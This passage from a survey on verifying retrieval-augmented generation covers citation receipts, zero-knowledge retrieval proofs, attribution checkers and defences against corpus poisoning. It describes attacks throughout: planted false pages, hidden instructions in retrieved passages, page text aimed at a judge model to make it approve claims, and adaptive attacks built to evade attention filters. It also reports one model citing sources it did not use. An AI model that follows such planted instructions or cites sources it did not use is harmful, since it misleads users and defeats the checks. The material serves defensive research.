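A genuine receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. Suppose the system fetched a wiki page on Monday that gave 1931, someone changed the page, and Tuesday's answer gives 1947 with Monday's receipt attached. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this by computing one fingerprint from the exact claim, the exact span of source text, the version of the source and the sequence of steps that led to the answer. They made 1,280 substitutions of this kind, and the software caught 1,275. It caught 99% of claims moved from one answer to another, whereas a citation with a separate log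 caught 18%. Writing and checking a receipt took less than a millisecond.

Hu and colleagues keep this check separate from attribution verification, which checks whether the source supports the claim. Their simplest test of support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source. It accepted all 16 misleading claims they wrote to fool it. For example, the test would accept a sentence that dates the Arlen Bridge to 1947 even if the same sentence in the source dates it to 1931, since only one word differs.

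### Proof against a dishonest operator

Receipts are only as trustworthy as the operator who signs them. An operator might skip the search to save money, use an old index or favour certain results, and then sign a false receipt. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkRAG* that customers of a hosted retrieval service cannot see its index, so they cannot tell whether a search was faithful.

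A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Applied to retrieval, it works in four steps:

1. Before taking any questions, the operator publishes a commitment *c*, a short value computed from the whole index. The operator cannot later find a different index that gives the same value.
2. The customer sends a question as a vector *q*.
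3. The operator runs the search and returns the results *R* with a proof.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against *c*, *q* and *R*.

Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, define what such a proof establishes. The operator knows an index *G* for which

R = Search(G, q) and c = Commit(G)

and the customer learns nothing about *G* beyond the results. To make the proof, the operator's software expresses each step of the search as equations between polynomials. The customer's software tests them at a random point, where a false equation would almost certainly fail.

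The main obstacle has been the amount of computation these proofs require. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) targets providers who bypass retrieval or advertise data they do not have. For a 37-gigabyte dataset, its proof took 96 seconds to produce and three seconds to check. Atlas, which followed a few months later, produced a proof in 0.8 seconds for an index of a million vectors and in 2.0 seconds for 100 million. Checking the proof for the million-vector index took 40 milliseconds. The datasets differ, so these times do not measure the exact gain, but proofs for each question now look practical for some services. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by producing a proof only when a customer challenges a result.

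A valid proof shows that the operator followed the agreed search method, which may not find the best passage. VeriRAG and V3DB divide the index into clusters and search only those nearest to the question. If the best page on the Arlen Bridge is in another cluster, the search misses it and the proof is still valid. Atlas proves a more accurate kind of search, which follows links between neighbouring vectors. The proofs in these systems do not cover the generator, which can answer without using the results. Other methods prove that a particular model produced a particular output, but according to Basu they take minutes per question, and a model that runs correctly can still produce a made-up fact.

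The operator also chooses what goes into the index. An operator who fills it with false pages and commits to it can produce valid proofs for all of them.

### The Arlen Bridge with valid receipts

All of these checks catch the first Arlen case, in which the generator cites a passage that does not exist. The registry has no such identifier, the quotation matches nothing and no receipt covers the passage. If the generator attaches a real identifier to its invented evidence, the citation passes the registry check but fails the quotation check.

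The other three cases pass because the system did retrieve the false pages and has a valid receipt for each. In the data void, every passage is false but has a valid receipt. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't change this, even with an honest operator, because a faithful search returns the planted passage and the proof confirms that it did.

A receipt records that a certain query returned a certain text at a certain time, whether or not the text is true. Of the claims that Basu's system marked as fully verified, 1.3% were wrong, mainly because the tool had returned an error. The error rate could be far higher on questions that an attacker had targeted. A publisher's signature on the document would add evidence of who wrote it, but the value of that evidence depends on the source's standing.

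Receipts are more useful once someone has discovered a planted passage. Suppose an attacker changes a year on a wiki page from 1931 to 1947, then restores it an hour later. Anyone who follows the citation after that will find 1931 and may blame the generator for misreading the page. If the operator kept the retrieved text with its receipt, they can check what the page contained at the time. They can then search for the text's fingerprint to find the other answers for which the system retrieved it.

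## Attribution verification: whether the source supports the claim and whether it produced it

A receipt can show that the system retrieved a county archive's page on the Arlen Bridge. It does not show whether the page supports the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, or whether the generator took the year from that page (causal use). A passage supports a claim if it entails it, meaning that if the passage is true, the claim must be true too.

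A cited page can support a claim that the generator did not take from it. A generator that learned the date in training may write "1931" from memory and then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. The citation checks out, but the page played no part in the answer. A generator may also take its answer from a page and garble it, so that the page produced the claim but does not support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2025) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the claim causally depends on the document. Receipts cover retrieval and attribution verification covers support, but checking causal dependence requires other methods.

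### From an answer to a verdict

The software that checks support first splits the answer into claims. Splitting it into sentences is not enough, because one sentence can contain several claims. "It opened in 1931, two years after the tunnel" contains two, and a checker can't judge either until "it" is replaced with the name of the bridge. Citations are also often attached to fragments of sentences. In the answers that Wallat and colleagues examined, the median cited phrase was four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A fragment such as "tallest" leaves out what is tallest and among what.

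Mistakes in splitting an answer into claims carry through to the verdict. If the splitter gets a year wrong, for example, the checker judges a claim that the answer didn't make. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) measured a rule-based splitter against a reference list of 263 claims. The splitter found 93.5% of them but produced 382 claims in total. When a matched claim contained values such as numbers or dates, the splitter preserved them exactly only 56% of the time.

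Some statements need no source of their own because they follow from earlier statements in the answer. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators identify where the statements in model-written answers came from. The annotators attributed 87% to the retrieved passages, 9% to reasoning from earlier statements, and most of the rest to the model's memory. A checker that requires a citation for every statement will fail a sound inference such as "so the bridge is younger than the tunnel."

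Next, the software pairs each claim with source text. If the generator cited passages, the software loads and joins them, since a claim may combine facts from two pages. If there are no citations, it searches the retrieved passages for the closest match.

The last step is the judgement. Many systems use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a fairly small model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A page that dates the opening to 1947 contradicts the claim of 1931, while a page with no date is neutral. Both fail. The claim passes if

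P(entailment | passage, claim) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold, often 0.5. NLI models are cheap to run but read little at a time. ProvenanceGuard limits the passage and claim together to 512 tokens, so the software must first choose which part of a long page to show. The alternative is a general language model with written instructions for judging support, known as a rubric. Fixed rules can back up either kind of judge. In ProvenanceGuard, a claim fails if it contains a number or date that the passage lacks, even when the NLI model reports entailment.

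### Citation recall and precision

The usual scores for a whole answer come from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for text with citations. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) restates their definitions. Let *s* be a statement and *C* the set of passages it cites.

- *s* is recalled if the passages in *C*, joined together, entail *s*.
- A citation *c* in *C* is precise if *C* entails *s* and, in addition, either *c* alone entails *s* or *C* without *c* no longer does.

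Citation recall is the share of statements that are recalled, and citation precision is the share of citations that are precise.

Suppose the system has retrieved three passages. Passage 1 dates the opening of the Arlen Bridge to 1931, passage 2 gives the bridge's length as 410 metres, and passage 3 dates the opening of the Arlen Tunnel to 1929. The generator writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Cites | Entailed by the cited passages together? | Precise citations |
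|---|---|---|---|
| The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. | 1, 2 | Yes | 1 |
| The bridge opened two years after the tunnel. | 1, 3 | Yes | 1, 3 |
| The bridge is the longest in the county. | 2 | No | None |

For the opening date, passage 2 is padding, because it gives no date and dropping it changes nothing. The comparison with the tunnel needs both its passages, so both citations are precise. The claim about the longest bridge fails because a length proves nothing without the lengths of other bridges. Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is

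2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60) = 0.63

To compute precision, the software drops a passage from the text that the checker reads, but it does not run the generator again. The score therefore measures whether the passage supports the claim, not whether it caused the generator to make the claim.

The definition of citation precision gives no credit to any citation unless the cited passages jointly entail the statement. Mody found that an earlier version of the scoring code had skipped this condition. It could therefore credit a page that gives 1931 even if the sentence also cited a page that gives 1947 and the two together did not entail the statement. Correcting the code lowered the average precision for uncompressed passages from 0.56 to 0.51 on one test set and changed the score on 98 of 944 questions. Two studies that report "citation precision" may therefore have measured slightly different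 things.

The text the checker uses to reach its verdict matters more. Some systems shorten the retrieved passages before the generator reads them, to save computing. Mody tested a method that rewrites them as summaries. The answers' citations had a precision of 0.86 when checked against the summaries but 0.12 against the original sentences, which Mody calls "attribution laundering". The size of the gap is uncertain, because the same NLI model matched summaries to their sources and scored the citations, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. The model found an original sentence for only 41% of the summaries on average, and may have missed others. A method that selects whole sentences instead of rewriting them scored 0.49 on both checks, so a reader can at least follow its citations back to the source.

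Entailment scores also leave out much of what people look for in a citation. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. Citation recall, computed by an NLI model, correlated with these ratings at only 0.41, while their own method, which gives a language model the question, the full answer and all the retrieved passages, reached 0.73. Part of the difference arises because the annotators also considered whether a citation was redundant and whether a more credible source was available. Any page that entails the statement receives full recall, so a film script that explains inertia scores as well as a physics textbook, even if the system retrieved both.

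### How accurate the checkers are

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues compared eight language models as judges of whether a cited source supports a claim. They took a long report on 25 topics and altered many of its claims, for example by changing a date, swapping cause and effect or exaggerating a figure. This gave 624 claims, each paired with a cited web page. Six models proposed labels, and a human reviewer checked them all. The cited pages supported only 18.4% of the claims.

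The judges' F1 scores for finding supported claims ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest, to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 49 times as much. With so few supported claims, the confidence intervals all overlapped, so the test does not show that any judge is better than another. The judges rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration. Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main weakness is excessive strictness, because the judges also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

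Judges with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how much a pass is worth. The published figures imply the following rates for two of the eight:

| Judge | F1 | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 82% | 14% | about 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 53% | 2.4% | about 22 |

A pass from GPT-OSS-120B is much stronger evidence of support than a pass from GPT-5.4-mini, but GPT-OSS-120B rejects nearly half of the good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejects fewer good citations but accepts about six times as many bad ones. An operator has to decide which error matters more, and F1 does not help with that. All the figures come from a single report with deliberately planted errors, and two of the eight judges had also helped produce the labels. Stronger models have come out since.

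A checker can also intervene while the system is writing. In *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the generator drafts an answer and an NLI model deletes the statements that their citations do not support. The generator then answers again from each useful passage separately, the NLI model filters those answers too, and the generator merges whatever is left. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of ambiguous factual questions, the NLI checks raised citation F1 from 68.9 to 77.7 out of 100, but the score for containing the expected answers barely changed, from 41.59 to 41.63. The gain in citation F1 may be somewhat inflated, because scores of this kind also come from an NLI model, which may share the checker's errors.

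Qian and colleagues also tried other checkers on 200 of the questions. Citation F1 was 80.1 with the NLI model, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when the Llama model checked its own statements. A small specialised checker can match a large general one. The low score for self-checking is consistent with a model tending to repeat its own misreadings, as the correlated errors of language-model judges suggest.

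Most checkers pool the evidence from all sources, so they miss claims attributed to the wrong source. Suppose an answer reads "According to the county archive, the bridge opened in 1947", but only a travel blog gives that year. A checker that searches all the retrieved text finds 1947 and passes the claim. ProvenanceGuard, built for agents that consult several tools, keeps each source's output separate. It finds the source closest in meaning to the claim, checks whether that source alone supports the claim, and then compares that source with the one the answer cites.

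Alvarez and colleagues tested this on 361 claims by medical agents, which draw on both patient records and research literature. The software blocked 99% of the claims it should have, but the published precision implies that it also blocked about 30% of the supported ones. Its F1 for blocking was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the best of four checkers that pool the evidence. It identified the right source for 86% of the claims that had one, which the other checkers do not attempt. It also caught all 50 swaps the researchers made between patient records and the literature, but these two kinds of source are easy to tell apart. On a harder set with many similar documents, it picked the right source only 50% of the time, and 39% when the alternatives included another patient's record on the same subject. The software does not check whether a source is correct.

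### Citations in working search systems

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured how often the citations of commercial systems fail. The title is their term for citations that lead to a real page but still mislead the reader. They asked ten web-search models from five providers 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. After downloading the cited pages, they had 761,495 sentence-source pairs left to evaluate.

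GPT-4o-mini rated each pair of sentence and cited source on three criteria. In 30.6% of pairs, the sentence distorted the source. In 27.1%, the source was the wrong type for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 5.1%, the source's purpose conflicted with the reader's, as when a factual question leads to a promotional page. Usually, the source either fully supported the sentence or did not contain the claim at all.

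The models that represented their sources most accurately were often not the ones that chose the best sources. GPT-5 used an unsuitable source in 8.0% of its citations but distorted the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku distorted the source in 12.3% of its citations and used an unsuitable one in 30.1%. Checking whether a source supports the claim would catch GPT-5's distortions but miss Claude Haiku's unsuitable sources, such as blogs. The three failures occurred together in 0.42% of all citations, which is the product of their separate rates. Evidence that a page supports a sentence is therefore little help in judging whether the page was suitable to cite.

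Long answers contain many citations that can fail, and depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of responses had at least one that failed in one of the three ways. Differences between providers accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in quality among the models, which suggests that the search software behind the models is responsible. A Perplexity reasoning model distorted 18% of its citations, compared with 34% for the company's standard model, but it was hardly better at choosing sources.

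GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 200. The findings about sources are less certain because Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the cited addresses. Forums blocked downloads most often, and since forums are among the less suitable sources, the researchers regard the failure rates they report as lower bounds. The rates could also be too high, because a page may have changed since the model read it, or the model may have received a different extract, and either would look like distortion.

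### Whether the passage produced the answer

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite that agree with it. These citations cannot show where the answer came from, however well the pages support it. Citations that the generator writes along with the answer may reflect what it used, but they are not guaranteed to.

Wallat and colleagues tested the second kind of system with Command-R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. They asked it questions from Natural Questions, with five passages each, and noted the short phrases to which it attached citations. For example, when they asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers". They then added the phrase to the end of another passage and asked again. In one case, they added the actor's name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that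 passage as a source for the casting.

The researchers counted only cases where the model repeated the original phrase. It cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was on an unrelated subject. The rate rose to 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The researchers infer that the model often generates an answer first and then finds matching words to cite. The 57% applies to one artificial condition and is not the share of all citations that are unfaithful. Even in that condition, a name added to a passage about the right film could be mistaken for real evidence. The 12% is harder to explain this way, because a speech by Nixon has no bearing on a film's cast. The study covers a single model from 2024.

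A removal test examines causal use more directly. Software runs the generator with all the retrieved passages *R*, runs it again without passage *z*, and compares how often it makes the claim *a* in answer to the question *q*:

effect(z) = P(a | q, R) − P(a | q, R without z)

Suppose the generator answers "1931" in 20 out of 20 runs with the archive's page and in 4 out of 20 without it. The page's effect is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the answer depends heavily on it.

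An effect of zero is harder to interpret. If two archives give 1931, the generator can still answer correctly when only one is removed, so each has an effect of zero even though the answer may depend entirely on the pair. A passage can also have an effect of zero because the model can produce the date from its training. Removing passages in groups would reveal the dependence on the pair, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 32 for five passages to 1,024 for ten.

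One can also alter a passage instead of removing it, for instance by changing 1931 to 1938, and see whether the answer changes to match. Wallat and colleagues proposed a version of this as a condition for a faithful citation but did not run it. A generator that used the original passage may switch to another passage or to its memory when the text is altered. The answer then stays the same even though the generator produced it differently, and current methods cannot trace the process well enough to detect this.

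Influence measures use numbers from inside the model, so they don't require running it repeatedly. One kind uses attention weights, which determine how much each word of the answer draws on each word of the input. Another uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to an input word would change the probability of a given output. Both are approximations. For example, a word can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer.

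### Influence as a sign of poison

If one planted passage among ten changes the answer, it must have influenced the generator more than the other nine did. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, first posted in 2025, use this reasoning to filter out poison. Their software adds up the attention that the answer's words give to the most-attended words in each passage *z_t*, and divides by the total for all *k* passages:

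share(z_t) = score(z_t) / (score(z_1) + … + score(z_k))

If ten passages were equally influential, each would have a 10% share. If one has 46% and the others 6% each, the variance of the shares is (36² + 9 × 4²)/10 = 144. This is well above the threshold of 26.2, which the researchers set after measuring clean passages. The filter removes the passage with the largest share, recalculates the variance, and repeats until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes an attacker could plant.

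The researchers tested the filter on five models, with ten passages per question, one of which was poisoned. Without a filter, the worst attack succeeded on 88% of questions. With it, average success rates were between about 5% and 7%, depending on the test set. When there was no attack, the filter lowered average accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. The method requires the model's attention weights. GPT-4o does not expose these, so the researchers used those of a small open model given the same text.

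Choudhary and colleagues then attacked their own filter, searching for wording that would produce the false answer while keeping attention evenly spread. These adaptive attacks succeeded on up to 35% of questions. They were slow, taking up to 10,000 seconds per question, and required full access to the model and the benign passages. The researchers tried only two search methods, on 20 questions per dataset, so 35% is not an upper limit. They do not claim that attention measures causal influence, and the attacks confirm that a passage can change the answer without attracting unusual attention.

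The filter also assumes that most passages are honest and that at least two of the honest ones support the right answer. Both assumptions hold in the third Arlen case, where seven honest passages give 1931. They fail in the data void, because planted passages that all give 1947 can share the attention evenly. If an archive page is the only honest passage that gives the year, it may attract the most attention, and the filter would then remove the right answer.

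Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for a different pattern, a false answer repeated in several planted passages. They give every token in a passage an influence score:

influence(x_i) = ‖∇_{x_i} log P(y | x)‖

Here *x* is the series of vectors that represent the input, *x_i* is the vector for one token, and *y* is a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:". The score measures how much a small change to *x_i* would change the probability that the model begins its reply with *y*. In the balanced setting, the software takes the five most influential tokens from each of five passages and keeps the phrases that recur in at least four. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of *y* and raises an alert if the same influential tokens recur in at least three passages.

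The method detected 88% of attacks that planted five texts per question and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the attacker's intended answer in about 81% of the attacks, which tells an investigator what to search for. But honest pages that agree can produce the same pattern. False alarms rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages directly supported the right answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell a true consensus from a planted one. In the second Arlen case, four websites that copied the same mistake could trigger an alert without an attack.

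False alerts matter more when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, the balanced setting would produce about 0.9 true alerts and 131 false ones per 1,000 questions, so roughly one alert in 150 would be real. The researchers therefore recommend the method for initial screening, with a further check on whatever it flags.

The attention filter can miss several coordinated texts that make up most of the retrieved passages, while the recurrence test does not cover a single text like those of CorruptRAG. An operator could run both, but would then have to deal with the errors of both.

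### When the attacker writes the support

A planted page that states the false year passes a support check just as a true page would. An answer that repeats 1947 and cites the page scores 1 for both citation recall and citation precision, and a better checker only passes it more reliably. The citation may well pass a removal test too, because without the planted page the answer goes back to 1931. The answer is then wrong even though its citation meets all the conditions Wallat and colleagues set for faithfulness.

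The attacker needs no extra work to get this support. If a text leads the generator to give a false year by stating it, another model that checks whether the year follows from the text will normally find that it does.

Strict checking can remove a true answer. If the generator learned the correct date, 1931, in training, but the only pages retrieved are the attacker's, which give 1947, software that deletes unsupported statements will delete 1931 and keep 1947. Zhao and colleagues suggested that what a model learned in training sometimes protects it against planted facts. Requiring a retrieved source for every statement removes that protection.

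Checking support is still worthwhile because it limits how an attacker can work. A false year can come from invention, misreading, a hidden command or a planted claim, but the check requires the year to be in a retrieved passage. A command to answer "1947" does not state that the bridge opened in 1947, so the checker should reject the answer unless the passage also makes that false claim. A page that merely mentions 1947 near the bridge's name should fail too. The attacker therefore has to state the falsehood openly, in a document that other checks can compare with the rest of the corpus.

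The citation also lets an investigator trace a false sentence to the passage, and from there to the document and any record of who added it. RAGForensics, a tool for investigating incidents, works back from an answer to the poisoned texts, but somebody has to doubt the answer first. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with three models, it detected between 85% and 99% of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. If an edit was anonymous, the investigator may get no further than the page. In systems that pass summaries to the generator, the investigator may be unable to trace a sentence past the summary unless the software records which sentences each summary came from.

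The checker also has to read the attacker's text. In the test by Leung and colleagues, the judge's prompt contained the text of the cited page alongside the claim. A page can therefore include text aimed at the checker, such as an instruction to approve the claim or an assurance that experts have confirmed it. If this works, the page no longer has to support the claim. Leung and colleagues altered the claims but not the pages, so their error rates don't measure this kind of attack. Telling the checker to ignore such text is not enough. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who knew which defence they faced got past most of the published defences they tested, including defences against hidden instructions.

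Commands in a page are less likely to work on an NLI model, because it only assigns one of three labels and isn't trained to follow instructions. Wording that exploits its errors might still mislead it. Fixed rules are harder to mislead. For example, a claim that gives the year 1947 fails ProvenanceGuard's rule on numbers and dates if the passage doesn't contain that year, whatever else the page says. But if the year is false and the page contains it, the claim satisfies the rule.

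## Agreement among the retrieved passages

Software can check whether the retrieved passages agree with one another. The language model wrote none of them, so it has little chance to fabricate their agreement. For example, an attacker may plant a page with a false date, but that doesn't change the date on a county archive's page. If the system retrieves both pages, software can detect that one gives 1931 and the other 1947. An attacker has a better chance of fabricating agreement than the model does, because they can plant enough passages that agree with one another.

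### Reading each passage alone

An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages into one prompt, where one passage can change how the generator interprets the rest. A CorruptRAG text, which makes its false answer look like the newer one, may lead the generator to treat nine accurate passages that give 1931 as copies of an old mistake. If the generator answers from each passage separately, the planted text can't discredit the others, and one answer out of ten is wrong.

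*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much damage one passage can do. The researchers gave small open models ten passages per question, one of them poisoned. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time. When the poisoned passage contained a hidden instruction instead of a false claim, Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Their defence, RobustRAG, has the generator answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, a design they call "isolate-then-aggregate". With RobustRAG, neither attack succeeded on more than 15% of questions.

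Isolating the passages from one another limits an attacker's influence to the answers that come from planted passages, but the other answers can still be wrong. The same model reads every passage, so if it tends to misread a certain phrasing, it may make that mistake on several passages, much as language-model judges on a panel make the same errors.

Isolation also makes some questions harder to answer. Answering "Did the Arlen Bridge open before the Arlen Tunnel?" requires two dates, and if they are on different pages, neither page is enough. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that can be answered from a single passage, and suggest splitting the others into simpler ones. A compromise is to have the model read passages in small groups. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups, so one planted passage spoils one answer in four instead of one in ten. In one test, grouping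 recovered the seven points of accuracy lost through isolation, but it weakened the protection.

### How many replaced passages a vote survives

The simplest way to combine the answers is a plain vote. Suppose *n1* passages give the right answer and *n2* give the most common wrong one. An attacker who can replace *m* passages does the most damage by replacing ones that give the right answer with ones that give the leading wrong answer. The right answer then has *n1* − *m* votes and the wrong one has *n2* + *m*, so the right answer survives if

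n1 − m > n2 + m, or equivalently n1 − n2 > 2m

Each replacement reduces the lead by two. A vote of 8 to 2 therefore survives two replacements but not three:

| Passages replaced | Votes for 1931 | Votes for 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

If the two wrong passages had given different years, *n2* would be 1, and the right answer would still win 5 to 4 after a third replacement. Passages that do not mention the date should not be counted. RobustRAG prompts the model to answer "I don't know" for these passages and leaves those answers out of the count.

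An attacker who can only add passages has less control, because the new passages push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top *k* and the attacker cannot choose which ones drop out. Suppose three planted passages that give 1947 enter the 8 to 2 vote. If the two original passages that gave 1947 ranked last, they drop out along with one that gave 1931, and the right answer, 1931, wins 7 to 3. If the last three all gave 1931, the vote is tied. Xiang and colleagues therefore set aside the last *m* passages and require a lead of more than *m* among the rest.

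The rule for replacements also works in reverse. Suppose an operator sees a vote of 8 to 2 on a live question and assumes that at most two of the ten passages are planted. Restoring the two honest passages they displaced could not change the winner, so the system would have given the same answer without the attack. The operator can work this out without knowing the right answer. But the assumed limit on planted passages, *m*, is a guess about the attacker, and an answer that would have been the same without an attack can still be false.

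### From votes to a certificate

Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, because "1931" and "It opened to traffic in 1931" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways of dealing with this. The first counts keywords:

1. The generator answers from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know".
2. Software extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts each of them once per answer, so a planted text gains nothing by repeating "1947".
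3. The software keeps the words whose count reaches a threshold, min(α*n*, β), where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know" and the operator sets α and β.
4. The generator writes the final answer from the surviving words, in alphabetical order, without seeing the passages.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set the threshold parameters α and β to 0.2 and 3. In the third Arlen case, where seven passages give 1931 and three planted ones give 1947, the threshold is min(2, 3) = 2. Both years pass, and the generator receives them without their counts. With the values used for longer answers, 0.4 and 4, the threshold is 4 and only 1931 passes. However, higher thresholds also discard more words from passages that were not planted.

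The second way combines the passages while the model writes the final answer. At each step, the model computes the probability of every next token separately for each passage, and software adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the software chooses the token with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the token the model would produce without any passages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. This method preserves more of a long answer than keywords do, but it needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not try it on GPT-3.5 because each token would have required separate calls to the service.

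Since both methods limit what a planted passage can add, it is often possible to list every answer that an attack could produce. With keywords, some words already have enough honest votes to survive whatever the attacker does. Others have so few that the planted passages cannot lift them over the threshold. The attacker controls only the words in between. Software tries every combination of these, generates the answer for each, and records the worst score:

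τ = min M(r, a), taken over every possible answer r

*M* scores an answer *r* against the correct answer *a*, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If τ is 1, the question has certified robustness, which means no planted text within the limit can make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. If there are more than 15 in-between words, the software stops and gives no certificate.

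With one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% of RealtimeQA questions with free-text answers and 26% to 36% of Natural Questions items. Real attacks did less damage than these figures allow for. Mistral-7B with keywords was certified on 38% of the RealtimeQA questions but answered 72% correctly under each of two attacks, so its accuracy under the worst possible attack is between those two figures. The certified share fell from 38% to 28% when the attacker could replace a passage of their choice instead of adding one, and to zero when half the passages were poisoned.

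Computing a certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages free of planted text, so certificates can be used to test a system in advance but cannot be computed for live answers. Running the defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

Software can also use disagreements between answers to decide which passages to keep, instead of merging the answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) starts as RobustRAG does, with an answer from each passage alone. An NLI model then compares every pair of answers, and the software draws a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two passages whose answers contradict each other. The software looks for the largest set of passages with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. In the third Arlen case, each of the seven honest passages contradicts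 each of the three planted ones, so the graph has 21 lines and the largest such set is the seven honest passages.

The generator then reads the surviving passages together and in full, which helps with long answers. When a language model scored biographies out of 100, ordinary RAG with Mistral-7B got 72.9 and ReliabilityRAG got 73.5. When the last of the ten passages contained a hidden instruction, ordinary RAG fell to 11.5 and ReliabilityRAG to 71.5. However, any planted passage that gets through the filter is again in the same prompt as the others.

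If two sets are equally large, the software takes the one with the higher-ranked passages. The rationale is that search engine developers have worked for two decades to prevent manipulation, so the top positions will be the hardest for an attacker to reach. This may hold for web search, but it is doubtful for systems that rank passages by similarity to the question. The texts planted by *PoisonedRAG* took nearly all the top places in such systems. In their tests, Shen and colleagues reordered the search results with a relevance model and then placed the poisoned passage at a position they chose. The tests therefore measure how well the defence works against an attacker at a given rank, but not how hard that rank is to reach.

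Rank matters more in the version for long lists. Checking every subset of 50 passages would take too long, so the software draws 20 random pairs of passages, has the generator answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. A passage's chance of selection falls by a tenth with each step down the ranking. The first passage therefore appears in about four of the 20 pairs, while the fiftieth has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% both without an attack and with the fiftieth passage poisoned, but 54% with the first poisoned.

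On questions for which every passage was relevant, this version still performed reasonably well with 40% of the passages poisoned. The same weights help explain this, because the poisoned passages were ranked lowest, and the last 20 of 50 passages together receive only 3.7% of the draws.

ReliabilityRAG has a weaker kind of proof than RobustRAG. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the NLI model rarely errs, the chance that a planted passage survives approaches zero as the number of passages grows. With 15 passages, three of them planted, and a mid-range value for the proof's free constant, the model may miss almost a quarter of the contradictions between honest and planted answers, but it may report a contradiction between two honest answers only about 2% of the time. Real disagreements between honest passages also count toward this second limit, which tightens as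 passages are added.

The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors on different pairs are independent. An attacker who finds one wording that the model misjudges can use it in every planted passage, and the model may then miss all of those passages' contradictions with the others. Simulations by Shen and colleagues make the same assumption, and in them a planted passage has almost no chance of surviving when up to about three in ten passages are planted.

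### Agreement measured in vectors

Two designs from 2026 compare passages as vectors, so they don't need a separate answer from each one. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and turns each group into one long vector. It looks for the group whose vector is closest to a majority of the others, on the assumption that most groups contain no poisoned passages. It then averages the vectors of the three chosen passages and gives the generator that average instead of their text.

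A majority of clean groups is harder to achieve than a majority of clean passages. With *K* passages, groups of *n* and ε planted passages, the requirement is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One planted passage in eight leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20, which is not, although six of the eight passages are honest. The main tests describe their poisoning rate as 20%, but 20% of eight rounds down to one passage. In further tests with four planted passages in 20, the requirement failed and the attacks still succeeded no more than 3% of the time, so the attacks were far from the worst case.

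The certificate in *PRA-RAG* limits how far planted passages can move the averaged vector, but it guarantees nothing directly about the answer. In the main tests, the limits under attack range from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the looser limits allow the average to lose all similarity to the clean one. Tan and colleagues say they do not rely on a strict separation between honest and poisoned passages, but in their appendix they assume a gap between clean and poisoned groups and explain that without one, no method based on such distances can guarantee a clean choice.

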